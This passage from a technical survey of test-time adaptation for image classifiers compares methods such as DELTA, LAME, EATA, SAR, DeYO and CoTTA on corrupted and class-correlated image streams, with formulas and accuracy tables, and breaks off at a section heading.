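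A memory of 64 images cannot be balanced over 100 classes. RoTTA's rules allow at most one image per class, so at least 36 classes are always missing. *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) argues that a memory can itself introduce label shift by forcing the model to learn the classes stored there. Its method uses a larger memory and trains on random batches from it. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that means storing far more images.

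### DELTA: renormalisation and class weights

DELTA is an add-on for TENT and similar methods. It doesn't require changing the source model or, at ordinary batch sizes, storing images. It keeps a moving average of each channel's mean and standard deviation, plus an estimate of each class's frequency.

Moving averages alone fix the statistics but break TENT, as Zhao and colleagues found on CIFAR-100-C. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

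| Method | Shuffled | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| BN statistics from each batch | 64.3 | 27.3 |
| BN statistics from moving averages | 64.8 | 63.5 |
| TENT | 68.5 | 23.7 |
| TENT with moving averages | 21.8 | 26.2 |
| TENT with batch renormalisation | 68.8 | 64.1 |

TENT fails with moving averages because the gradient is computed as if they were constants. In ordinary batch normalisation, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch, so if an earlier layer doubles all its outputs, the next normalisation layer cancels the change. The gradient normally includes this effect. With moving averages it doesn't, so it indicates that larger outputs would lower the entropy, and the parameters keep growing.

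Test-time batch renormalisation, the first part of DELTA, keeps the gradient of the batch statistics but produces the output of the moving averages:

$$v^*=\frac{v-\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}\,r+d,\qquad r=\frac{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{avg}}},\qquad d=\frac{\mu_{\text{batch}}-\mu_{\text{avg}}}{\sigma_{\text{avg}}}.$$

Substituting $r$ and $d$ gives $v^*=(v-\mu_{\text{avg}})/\sigma_{\text{avg}}$, the same value as normalising with the moving averages. The backward pass treats $r$ and $d$ as constants, but the gradient still flows through $\mu_{\text{batch}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$. After each batch, the averages move towards the new statistics, by 5% of the difference in the CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C tests.

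The second part of DELTA reweights the loss. It keeps a running average $z$ of the predicted class probabilities and gives an image with predicted class $k$ the weight $1/(z_k+\varepsilon)$, scaled so that the weights in a batch average 1. For example, if $z$ is 0.5 for cars and 0.1 for pedestrians, then in a batch with one image predicted as each, the car gets a weight of about 0.33 and the pedestrian about 1.67. This reduces the influence of the class that dominates the stream without requiring the predictions in a batch to be balanced.

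The next table shows accuracy in per cent for three values of the Dirichlet parameter.

| Benchmark and method | Shuffled | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C, BN statistics | 64.6 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 35.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C, TENT | 68.7 | 54.6 | 49.7 | 33.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C, TENT with DELTA | 69.5 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 67.1 |
| ImageNet-C, BN statistics | 31.5 | 21.8 | 19.2 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet-C, TENT | 42.7 | 26.0 | 22.1 | 12.1 |
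| ImageNet-C, TENT with DELTA | 45.1 | 43.7 | 43.1 | 40.3 |

DELTA slightly improves accuracy on shuffled streams. On correlated streams, most of the improvement comes from correcting the normalisation statistics. In one CIFAR-100-C run with the parameter at 0.5, renormalisation alone raised TENT's accuracy from 50.2% to 66.7%, while the class weights alone raised it only to 51.1%.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the class weights with a diversity term, which assumes balanced classes. Both versions used renormalised statistics and an entropy loss that favours confident images. On shuffled ImageNet-C, the class weights gave 49.9% and the strongest diversity term listed gave 48.9%. At 0.5, they gave 47.4% and 27.7% respectively.

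DELTA needs a small change to handle batches of one image. It predicts each image as it arrives, but saves recent images and updates the model on them as a group. On shuffled CIFAR-100-C images, it reached 69.1% accuracy, compared with 1.6% for TENT, when the averages started from the stored training statistics. Starting them from the first test image lowered DELTA's accuracy to 65.4%.

On real video, the gain over the unadapted model was again modest. On YouTube clips with 21 kinds of object, the unadapted model was 74.0% accurate, TENT 51.7%, and TENT with DELTA 75.7%.

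### Other estimates of the statistics

Test-time moving averages are older than DELTA. *MixNorm* (2021) uses online estimates for small batches and for batches with mixed corruptions, but notes that TENT may do better on large batches with only one corruption. *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a moving average to include more classes in the estimate, with no training or tuning.

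An average that reaches further back covers more classes but reacts more slowly when the corruption changes. Zhao and colleagues gave each new batch of 200 images a weight of 5%, so their average mostly reflects the last 4,000 images. Gong and colleagues tested ONDA, an older method that gives each update a weight of 10%. On correlated CIFAR-10-C, it lowered the error of plain batch statistics only from 73.4% to 63.6%.

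A single average per channel does not solve the problem of mixed corruptions, such as those in Schneider and colleagues' shuffled test. In *Un-Mixing Test-Time Normalization Statistics*, Tomar, Vray and colleagues (2024) propose UnMix-TNS, which keeps several sets of running statistics. According to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), each test image updates the sets it most resembles, and the layer mixes the image's own statistics with them. For example, one set could come to represent fog and another darkness. Tomar and colleagues report that the method also works with very small batches and single images.

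### LAME: correcting only the outputs

Boudiaf and colleagues doubt that a deployed network should change at all. Their method, LAME (Laplacian adjusted maximum-likelihood estimation), keeps every parameter and stored statistic fixed. It adjusts only the predicted probabilities, one batch at a time, on the assumption that images with similar features belong to the same class. Let $q_i$ be the network's probabilities for image $i$, $z_i$ the corrected ones, and $w_{ij}$ the similarity of two images' features. LAME minimises

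$$\sum_i \text{KL}(z_i\,\|\,q_i)-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,z_i^{\top}z_j.$$

The first term penalises departures from the network's predictions, and the second rewards agreement between similar images. The solution comes from repeating one update until it settles:

$$z_{ik}\leftarrow\frac{q_{ik}\exp\left(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jk}\right)}{\sum_{k'}q_{ik'}\exp\left(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jk'}\right)}.$$

Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 0.45 for "car" and 0.55 for "pedestrian", and two similar images, each with $w=1$, have 0.9 for "car". The first update multiplies the car probability by $e^{1.8}$ and the pedestrian probability by $e^{0.2}$. After rescaling, the image's car probability is 0.80. Correlated streams make this correction more reliable, because similar images in a batch more often share a class.

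In Gong and colleagues' tests, LAME lowered the error on correlated CIFAR-10-C from 42.3% to 36.2% but raised it to 44.1% on the shuffled stream. The gain also depends on how good the original predictions are, because LAME can spread correct predictions to similar images but cannot repair features that noise has damaged. On the correlated stream, the error fell from 8.5% to 3.6% under brightness changes, but only from 74.0% to 73.6% under Gaussian noise.

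Boudiaf and colleagues' tests of tuning provide the strongest evidence for caution. They chose the settings that gave each method its best average over 12 validation scenarios, then kept those settings for seven test scenarios. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent on two public versions of ResNet-50, the first of which they used for tuning.

| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
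| No adaptation | 52.1 | 53.4 |
| TENT | 49.7 | 28.5 |
| LAME | 55.7 | 57.7 |

TENT's settings did not transfer even to a network with the same architecture. However, the scenarios were unfavourable to TENT because batches held only 16 images and only two of the seven scenarios used corrupted images. The others used video or ImageNet-V2, where new batch statistics don't help. For a camera facing steady, heavy noise, TENT or DELTA can recover far more accuracy than LAME. LAME is safer when the type of stream is unknown, and it takes about half the time and memory.

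### Retests in 2025 and 2026

RoTTA's stability comes with lower accuracy on larger images. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested it on ImageNet-C with the corruption changing over time. Accuracy rose from 18.0% without adaptation to 29.1% on a shuffled stream and 29.7% on a correlated one. Both figures are below the 31.5% that Zhao and colleagues measured for simple batch statistics on shuffled images. ETA, a version of EATA that filters the images it learns from, reached 43.6% on both streams.

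ETA's result does not prove that it copes with correlated classes. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, its accuracy fell from 48.0% on shuffled ImageNet-C to 9.7% with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, which the 2026 test also used. The 2026 stream was probably much less correlated in practice. RoTTA did far worse than the unadapted network on CCC, a benchmark of very long streams.

*BP-TTA* (2026) points out that RoTTA is slow to adapt to sudden changes. RoTTA trains only on images from its memory, so after a sudden change from fog to darkness it keeps learning from foggy images. BP-TTA instead starts from the incoming batch, drops surplus images of common classes and adds images of rare classes from memory.

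Networks without batch normalisation avoid the faulty batch statistics, but entropy minimisation may still not help. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested TENT on CLIP with correlated streams and found no consistent improvement.

Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, adapt to single images without estimating the target distribution from the stream. Their method, OriTTA, uses the source model to fix a target direction for each class before any test image arrives, then pulls the features of selected images towards the direction of their predicted class. It also stores one image per predicted class. If reclassifying those images shows that the model has collapsed, OriTTA resets it. At batch size 1, OriTTA had the highest mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C in all 16 tested combinations of network, protocol and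 stream order, without separate tuning for each.

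## Choosing samples and steadying updates: EATA and SAR

NOTE, RoTTA and DELTA mainly repair the batch statistics. EATA and SAR instead keep entropy minimisation and control its gradient steps. Both choose which images the model learns from. EATA also limits how far important parameters can move, and SAR changes how each step is computed.

### The three steps of EATA

*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* introduced EATA (efficient anti-forgetting test-time adaptation), which trains the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as TENT. The method grew out of an experiment in which a ResNet-50 adapted to Gaussian noise using only some of the test images. Learning from the lowest-entropy images helped most, and adding the highest-entropy images lowered accuracy.

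EATA therefore begins by dropping every image whose prediction entropy $H$ exceeds a threshold,

$$E_0=0.4\,\log C.$$

With 1,000 classes, $\log C$ is 6.91 and the threshold is 2.76. A prediction split evenly over about 16 classes has the same entropy, so the model can still be updated on images whose predictions are quite uncertain. Each image below the threshold gets the weight $e^{E_0-H}$. A prediction of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.80 and a weight of 7.1, while a prediction with an entropy of 2.5 has a weight of only 1.3.

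The next step drops images whose predictions resemble recent ones, because they would add nearly the same gradient. EATA keeps a running average of the predictions it has learned from, in which each new batch counts for 10%. It skips an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction and this average is 0.05 or more on ImageNet, or 0.4 or more on CIFAR-10. For example, if the average gives 5% to "car" and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 classes, a fully confident "car" prediction has a similarity of 0.86, so EATA skips it. It keeps a fully confident prediction of any other class, which has a similarity of 0.02. The rule also removes some uncertain predictions: if the average is uniform, an even split over three classes has a similarity of 0.055, so EATA skips it.

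The third step protects what the model knows about clean images. EATA adds a penalty for moving each parameter $\theta_i$ away from its original value $\theta_i^o$:

$$L=S(x)\,H(x)+\lambda\sum_i\omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^o)^2,\qquad
\omega_i=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\frac{\partial\,\ell(x_q,\hat y_q)}{\partial\theta_i^o}\right)^2.$$

Here $S(x)$ is the image's weight, or zero if either filter drops it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance $\omega_i$ estimates the parameter's Fisher information from $Q$ clean images, with the source model's own predictions $\hat y_q$ as labels and cross-entropy as the loss $\ell$. A parameter has high importance if small changes to it strongly affect the predictions on clean images. The penalty for moving a parameter by a given amount is proportional to its importance.

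The penalty requires clean images, though not labels, so EATA doesn't quite meet the definition of fully test-time adaptation. The experiments used 2,000 images, but results were stable with 300. EATA computes the importances only once, so a model owner who cannot share images could release the importances with the model instead.

### Accuracy, gradient steps and forgetting

The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, averaged over the 15 corruptions. ETA is EATA without the penalty. The last column gives the number of images that went through a backward pass.

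| Method | Error, % | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| BN statistics only | 66.5 | 0 |
| TENT | 57.4 | 50,000 |
| ETA | 51.9 | 26,031 |
| EATA | 52.2 | 25,150 |
| EATA, never reset | 52.0 | 28,243 |

EATA has a lower error than TENT while learning from about half the images. A quarter of the average gain comes from contrast changes, where TENT's error is 74.9% and EATA's is 55.7%. On brightness changes, where TENT already does well, the two methods differ by 0.6 percentage points.

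The entropy filter accounts for most of the improvement. Under Gaussian noise, it lowered TENT's error from 71.6% to 65.7% and the number of backward passes from 50,000 to 26,694. The similarity filter then cut the backward passes to 19,121 but lowered the error by only another 0.7 points. EATA also takes larger steps than TENT at the same learning rate, because every selected image has a weight above 1, but this does not explain the gain. At severity 5, raising TENT's learning rate only increased its error, and at severity 3, TENT's best rate gave an error of 43.9%, compared with 42.6% for EATA.

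EATA uses fewer backward passes than TENT, but its running time does not fall in proportion, because standard software computes gradients for the whole batch even when most images have a weight of zero. On one graphics processor, TENT took 113 seconds for 50,000 images and EATA took 102. EATA's accuracy advantage grows as it processes more images. With Gaussian noise, it led TENT by about 1 percentage point after 256 images and by almost 7 after 10,000.

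The penalty matters most when the model is not reset between corruptions. Without resets, TENT's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell to 0% after the first three corruptions, while EATA's accuracy on clean images stayed close to its original level throughout. Even with a reset before each corruption, TENT lost some clean accuracy, and it lost more after stronger corruptions, in line with the results of Rusak and colleagues. ETA and EATA have almost the same error on corrupted images, so the penalty protects clean accuracy with little effect on adaptation.

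EATA also handles mixed corruptions better than TENT. On a stream that shuffled all 15 corruption types together at severity 5, TENT lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.0% to 2.3%, while EATA raised it to 26.6%. But EATA does not solve the problem of correlated classes, as ETA's collapse in Zhao and colleagues' tests showed.

### EATA-C: agreement instead of confidence

Like other self-learning methods, EATA makes a network more accurate but also overconfident. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced the loss in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*. Their method, EATA-C, runs each selected image through the full network and then through a sub-network that skips some layers at random. It trains the sub-network to match a blend of the two predictions, which doesn't require either prediction to become more confident.

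EATA-C adds a term that treats disagreement between the two versions as a sign of doubt. The term lowers the entropy of the prediction when both versions rank the same class first and raises it when they do not. EATA-C keeps the similarity filter, entropy threshold and Fisher penalty but drops the entropy weights.

Tan and colleagues tested both methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with the corruptions following one another and no resets.

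| Network and method | Accuracy, % | Calibration error, % |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, BN statistics only | 33.7 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50, EATA | 48.4 | 14.3 |
| ResNet-50, EATA-C | 49.5 | 5.7 |
| Vision transformer, unadapted | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| Vision transformer, EATA | 62.6 | 14.6 |
| Vision transformer, EATA-C | 66.7 | 5.1 |

On the transformer, EATA-C is better than the unadapted network on both measures. On ResNet-50, its calibration is still worse than with new batch statistics alone.

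Training for agreement accounts for most of the accuracy gain. In tests on the transformer with a reset before each corruption, it reached 65.6% accuracy without any filter, whereas the entropy term alone reached 53.4%. Adding the filters to a version with both terms and the penalty avoided many backward passes but lowered accuracy slightly, from 66.4% to 65.9%. Filtering images therefore seems to compensate for a weakness of the entropy loss and may matter less for other losses. Tan and colleagues trained their source networks with random layer skipping, so these results may not carry over to networks trained without it.

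### Why entropy minimisation collapses without batch normalisation

Bad batch statistics are an obvious reason TENT fails on difficult streams. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether removing the dependence on the batch would be enough to prevent these failures. They compared ResNet-50s with batch and group normalisation and a vision transformer with layer normalisation on three kinds of stream. One mixes the 15 corruptions, another delivers a single image at a time, and the third has unbalanced classes, with all the images of one class arriving together in the extreme case.

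The group- and layer-normalised networks did better on all three streams, but they still failed often. Under Gaussian noise at severity 5, the group-normalised ResNet gradually came to assign every image to the same class. Niu and colleagues tracked the size of the gradient during this run and found that it jumped as the collapse began, then fell almost to zero. At severity 3, the gradient stayed within a stable range and the model improved. The fall at severity 5 is expected because the entropy gradient vanishes when predictions are nearly certain, so the loss does almost nothing to reverse the collapse.

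Niu and colleagues concluded that some noisy images produce large gradients that cause the model to collapse. The jump in gradient size alone does not prove this, since a collapse already under way could also produce large gradients. They tried clipping large gradients, but a low limit left almost no improvement over the unadapted transformer, and a higher one did not prevent the collapse. A suitable limit would also differ between networks and corruptions, because their gradients have different scales.

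Entropy is easier to filter on than gradient size because it always lies between 0 and $\log C$. Many images with large gradients also have high entropy, so Niu and colleagues reused EATA's entropy threshold of 2.76 to remove them. But some images with low entropy also have large gradients, and they pass the filter.

### SAR's two-step update and reset

SAR, for sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation, deals with the remaining large gradients by steering the model towards flat regions of the loss, where a bad step does little damage. It minimises the highest entropy within a small distance $\rho$ of the current parameters $\theta$:

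$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} H(x;\theta+\epsilon).$$

Finding the exact maximum would be slow, so SAR approximates it in two steps:

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla H(x;\theta)}{\|\nabla H(x;\theta)\|},\qquad
\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla H(x;\theta+\hat\epsilon).$$

SAR first moves the parameters a distance $\rho=0.05$ in the direction that raises entropy fastest. It computes the gradient there, returns to the starting point and uses that gradient for the descent step.

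The one-parameter loss $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$ shows the effect. Its gradient is $h\theta$, and a larger $h$ makes the valley narrower. Suppose $\theta=0.001$, almost at the bottom. Ordinary descent uses the gradient there, which is 0.001 in a wide valley with $h=1$ and 0.1 in a narrow one with $h=100$. SAR uses the gradient at $\theta=0.051$, which is 0.051 in the wide valley and 5.1 in the narrow one. With a learning rate of 0.01, SAR's update barely moves the parameter in the wide valley but moves it to −0.05 in the narrow one, so the model can settle only where the loss is fairly flat.

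For cases that still fail, SAR keeps a running average of the prediction entropy on the images it learns from, with a weight of 10% on the newest value, and resets the model to its original parameters if the average drops below 0.2. This makes collapse easy to detect, because a collapsed model is nearly certain about everything. But the 0.2 limit does not depend on the number of classes, and a healthy network may be that confident on an easy ten-class task, so the limit would need checking before use.

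SAR needs two backward passes for each image it accepts, but it accepts few. In one test with Gaussian noise, it used 12,710 of 50,000 images and took 115 seconds, compared with 110 for TENT. Unlike EATA, it needs no clean images.

### Results on the three streams

The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-C at severity 5. "Sorted" means the images arrive class by class. Niu and colleagues did not run SAR on the batch-normalised network.

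| Network and stream | Unadapted | TENT | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm, mixed corruptions | 18.0 | 2.3 | 26.8 | not run |
| ResNet-50, batch norm, single images | 18.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | not run |
| ResNet-50, batch norm, sorted | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | not run |
| ResNet-50, group norm, mixed corruptions | 30.6 | 13.4 | 38.1 | 38.3 |
| ResNet-50, group norm, single images | 30.6 | 21.5 | 36.5 | 34.5 |
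| ResNet-50, group norm, sorted | 30.6 | 22.0 | 31.6 | 37.2 |
| Vision transformer, mixed corruptions | 29.9 | 16.5 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| Vision transformer, single images | 29.9 | 47.7 | 46.6 | 56.3 |
| Vision transformer, sorted | 29.9 | 47.3 | 49.9 | 58.0 |

SAR improved average accuracy in every case tested, but it lowered accuracy on some corruptions. On the sorted stream, the group-normalised ResNet's accuracy fell from 40.4% to 23.9% on snow and from 18.7% to 7.1% on elastic distortion.

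How much each part helps depends on the network. For the transformer on the sorted stream, the entropy filter raised accuracy from 47.6% to 53.1%, the two-step update raised it to 54.5%, and the reset raised it to 58.2%. The reset's gain came entirely from snow and frost. For the group-normalised ResNet, the two-step update helped more, raising the average from 31.7% to 37.0%, and more than half of that gain came from fog. On mixed corruptions, the update added only 0.1 points for this network.

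Much of SAR's lead over TENT on that mixed stream may come from a less prominent choice: SAR leaves $\gamma$ and $\beta$ unchanged in the last stage of a ResNet and the last blocks of a transformer, while TENT trains them in every normalisation layer. With SAR's three main parts switched off, the group-normalised ResNet still scored 33.5%, compared with 13.4% for TENT. Niu and colleagues do not comment on this difference, but the frozen last stage probably causes it.

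The comparison with EATA is also uneven, because Niu and colleagues ran EATA with a threshold of $0.1\log C$, or 0.69, instead of the 2.76 that its own paper recommends. The stricter threshold can reduce accuracy. In Tan and colleagues' tests on a transformer with Gaussian noise, EATA reached 39.5% with the stricter threshold and 50.5% with the recommended one. With the recommended threshold, EATA also beat SAR on a stream of successive corruptions without resets, by 48.4% to 44.0% on a batch-normalised ResNet-50 and by 62.6% to 58.2% on the transformer. Those images arrived in random class order, so the result does not show which method is better on a stream sorted by class.

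### Batch or group normalisation

Niu and colleagues recommend group or layer normalisation for adaptation, whereas Rusak and colleagues found that batch-normalised networks gain far more from it. The two findings come from different test streams. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the SAR study, allows a direct comparison because it also reports results for TENT on the group-normalised ResNet under ordinary conditions, with one corruption at a time and the classes shuffled. The table shows accuracy before and after TENT.

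| Stream | Batch norm | Group norm |
|---|---|---|
| One corruption, shuffled | 18.0 → 42.6 | 30.6 → 25.1 |
| Mixed corruptions | 18.0 → 2.3 | 30.6 → 13.4 |
| Single images | 18.0 → 0.1 | 30.6 → 21.5 |
| Sorted by class | 18.0 → 2.1 | 30.6 → 22.0 |

Batch normalisation performs best by a wide margin on the ordinary stream because the layer can replace its statistics. On the other three streams, the new statistics are wrong and the network becomes almost useless. Larger batches help only a little. With 1,024 images per batch, TENT reached 16.4% accuracy on the mixed stream, still below the unadapted network.

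The group-normalised network is more stable only in that it loses less accuracy. At this severity, TENT makes it worse on all four streams, and it needs a method such as SAR to benefit from adaptation. Its higher starting accuracy may not come from the normalisation layer alone, because Niu and colleagues took the two networks from different software libraries.

Layer normalisation does not guarantee stability. When TENT adapted ConvNeXt, a layer-normalised convolutional network, to the sorted stream, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 29.4% at severity 5 but rose from 65.4% to 67.5% at severity 3. The choice of network should therefore depend on the expected images. A batch-normalised network suits a steady corruption with varied classes, and a group- or layer-normalised one is safer when nobody controls the order of the images.

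### Confident for the wrong reason

EATA and SAR treat low entropy as a sign that a prediction is safe to learn from. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) object to this in *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*. A network can be very confident because of the background. If it confidently classifies a cow on a beach as a camel because of the sand, an entropy filter keeps the image and the update reinforces the mistake.

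Their method, DeYO, short for "destroy your object", adds a test. It makes a copy $x'$ of the image in which the object is no longer recognisable, for example by cutting the picture into patches and shuffling them. It then measures how much probability the predicted class $\hat y$ loses:

$$\Delta=p_{\hat y}(x)-p_{\hat y}(x').$$

If the probability of "camel" falls only from 0.90 to 0.85, the network probably relied on the sand, which survives the shuffling. A fall to 0.20 means it probably relied on the animal's shape. DeYO learns from images that have both low entropy and a large drop. Because this test treats shape as the right evidence, it may reject a correct prediction based on texture, such as a leopard's spots.

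In Niu and colleagues' 2025 comparison, DeYO reached 43.9% on the group-normalised ResNet and 62.3% on the transformer on the sorted stream, compared with 37.2% and 58.0% for SAR. Low entropy is therefore a better guide when combined with a check on shape. However, when the corruptions followed one another without resets, DeYO's score on the ResNet fell from 46.1% on the third corruption to 0.4% on the fifth, so better selection of images did not keep the model stable over a long run.

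*Panda* (2026), which adapts vision-language models such as CLIP, uses shuffled images to correct predictions rather than to decide which samples to learn from, as DeYO does. It cuts the images of a batch into patches and reassembles them at random into pictures that show no object but still carry the corruption. It then subtracts the average features of these pictures from the features of each test image. This "negative augmentation" aims to remove the part of the features that comes from the corruption and that draws many images towards the same few classes.

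### Collapse inside the features: SAR²

The 2025 extension looks for signs of collapse before it reaches the predictions. Niu and colleagues measured two properties of the features that enter the final classifier. Redundancy is the sum of the squared correlations between different features, scaled by their number. Inequity measures whether the average feature vector $\mu$ favours a class:

$$I=\log C+\sum_c p'_c\log p'_c,\qquad p'=\text{softmax}(h(\mu)),$$

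where $h$ is the classifier. If the classifier assigns equal probability to every class for the average vector, $I$ is zero. If it is certain of one class, $I$ is $\log C$, or 6.9 for ImageNet.

Inequity and redundancy were both higher under severe noise even before adaptation. As TENT adapted the group-normalised ResNet, inequity grew faster and faster before the model collapsed, and redundancy rose sharply when it did. At severity 3, where TENT worked, both stayed stable.

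SAR² adds both measures to SAR's loss as penalties. It computes them from stored average feature vectors, one for each predicted class, which it updates as images arrive. The current batch alone is not enough, because a sorted batch contains only one class and correlations cannot be computed from a single image. The table compares accuracy at severity 5. "Continuous" means sorted images with successive corruptions and no resets.

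| Network and stream | SAR | DeYO | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, group norm, mixed | 38.3 | 38.6 | 43.3 |
| ResNet-50, group norm, single images | 34.5 | 44.4 | 53.8 |
| ResNet-50, group norm, sorted | 37.2 | 43.9 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-50, group norm, continuous | 27.4 | 9.7 | 49.3 |
| Vision transformer, mixed | 57.1 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| Vision transformer, single images | 56.3 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
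| Vision transformer, sorted | 58.0 | 62.3 | 64.6 |
| Vision transformer, continuous | 60.9 | 43.2 | 63.4 |

SAR² performs best on every stream, and its advantage is greatest on the continuous stream with the ResNet. Its reset did not trigger in any experiment. Part of the gain over SAR may come from a learning rate four to five times as high, although the penalties may make such a rate safe. SAR² takes about twice as long as TENT.

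A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that the state of the features matters. Niu and colleagues took six training steps with the two penalties before starting unmodified TENT on Gaussian noise. These steps raised TENT's accuracy on the sorted stream from 2.6% to 33.5%.

Inequity resembles SHOT's diversity term, but it makes one prediction from the averaged features, whereas the diversity term averages the predictions. On small ImageNet batches, the diversity term discourages confident predictions, a problem that Mummadi and colleagues reduced with a running average. Inequity allows confident predictions for every image because the average feature vector can still be neutral. Adding the diversity term to TENT on the ordinary stream raised the group-normalised ResNet's accuracy from 25.1% to 38.2%, and adding inequity instead raised it to 48.9%. Calibration error fell from 48.7% to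 20.2% with the diversity term and to 7.5% with inequity.

### Separate updates for separate corruptions: MoETTA

All these methods learn one set of changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ shared by all images, which may be a poor compromise when a stream mixes noise, fog and blur. In *MoETTA* (2026), Fan, Jiang and colleagues measured how much the ideal changes differ between corruptions. They ran TENT separately on each ImageNet-C corruption and compared the directions in which the parameters moved from their starting values. The average cosine similarity over all pairs was 0.69, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and a negative value means opposite ones.

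The directions conflict less than Fan and colleagues suggest when they describe them as misaligned and potentially conflicting. The average similarity is 0.69, so much of what the model learns from one corruption points the same way as what it learns from another. This average is also higher than the value of about 0.5 that they derive for a simple random model of the adapted parameters. One corruption had a similarity close to zero with some of the others. It may need a different update, but TENT often collapses on particular corruptions, and the direction of a collapse would also look unusual.

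MoETTA gives each layer normalisation in a vision transformer several alternative sets of changes, called experts. A small router uses the average of the image's features at that layer to select one expert. The layer adds the selected expert's values to the original $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which stay fixed. The experts start at zero, so the network initially behaves as before. An extra loss term spreads the images over the experts, because otherwise the router could send them all to one.

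MoETTA also filters by entropy, but its threshold is the average entropy of all images so far. It learns only from images below this threshold and, like EATA, gives more weight to the more confident ones. Under heavy noise, the threshold rises with the model's uncertainty, whereas a fixed limit of 2.76 might exclude nearly every image.

Fan and colleagues report that it was more accurate than the competing methods on mixed ImageNet-C and on two broader mixtures. One adds drawings, artistic renditions and photographs that classifiers usually get wrong, and the other also includes clean images. The result supports separate updates for mixed streams, while the similarity of 0.69 helps explain why a single shared update, as in EATA and SAR, already recovers much of the lost accuracy.

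## Long streams and fair comparisons: RDumb and later benchmark tests

In the usual ImageNet-C test, the model returns to its source weights before each new corruption. Each corruption has 50,000 images, so a method using batches of 64 takes only 782 steps between resets. A method that improves for 1,000 steps and then fails would do well on all 15 corruptions. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 50,000 images in under half an hour, and its model keeps running without a reset when the weather changes.

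In continual test-time adaptation, the model adapts to one corruption after another without being reset, and it gets no signal when the corruption changes. Maharana and colleagues warn that the model may forget what it knew about clean images, and that its mistakes may build up because each wrong prediction it trains on makes further wrong predictions more likely.

### CoTTA

CoTTA, short for continual test-time adaptation, made this setting popular in 2022. It starts with two copies of the source model, a teacher and a student, and trains the student to match the teacher's predictions. After each step, the teacher's weights move 0.1% of the way towards the student's. If the source model has low confidence on an image, the student is trained on the average of the teacher's predictions for several altered versions of that image. RoTTA also uses a slowly updated teacher.

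CoTTA trains all the weights, so it needs some protection against forgetting. After each step, every weight $\theta_i$ has a small chance $p$ of returning to its source value $\theta_i^S$:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow m_i\,\theta_i^S+(1-m_i)\,\theta_i,\qquad m_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(p).$$

With $p=0.001$, each weight returns to its source value once every 1,000 steps on average. About 37% of the weights go 1,000 steps without being restored, so the network is always a mixture of old and new weights.

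Carrying knowledge from one corruption to the next can help or hurt. When Yu and colleagues removed the restarts between corruptions on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, CoTTA's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 83.5%. On ImageNet-C at severity 5 with a ResNet-50, removing them lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 38.9% to 33.6% and TENT's from 43.8% to 37.1%. The accuracy of EATA, which filters the images it trains on and penalises changes to important parameters, fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%.

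### Continuously Changing Corruptions

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, suspected that even these streams were too short. The usual stream joins the 15 severity-5 sets of ImageNet-C into 750,000 images. Its difficulty also jumps from one corruption to the next, so accuracy may fall only because the images have become harder.

Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), keeps the difficulty steady and changes the corruption gradually. They built it as follows:

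1. Each image gets two ImageNet-C corruptions, one applied after the other. Each has a severity between 0 and 5, in steps of 0.25.
2. An unadapted ResNet-50 classifies 5,000 images under every combination. There are 210 ordered pairs of corruptions and 441 pairs of severities, which makes about 463 million images.
3. Each run has a target accuracy for this network: 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard).
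4. To move from fog to noise, for example, the program repeatedly weakens the fog or strengthens the noise by one step. It chooses the path that keeps the network's accuracy closest to the target.
5. At each point on the path, it draws 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 photographs, crops and flips them at random, and applies the two corruptions. Once the fog has gone, it starts on a third corruption.

At Medium difficulty, a transition has 34 points on average. With 2,000 images at each point, a transition lasts about 68,000 images, so a run of 7.5 million images contains roughly 110 transitions. At 30 frames a second, the run would be almost three days of video. The images are made from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, so each photograph appears about 150 times per run, though with different crops and corruptions. Three difficulties, three speeds and three random orders give 27 runs.

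### Methods that fell below the unadapted model

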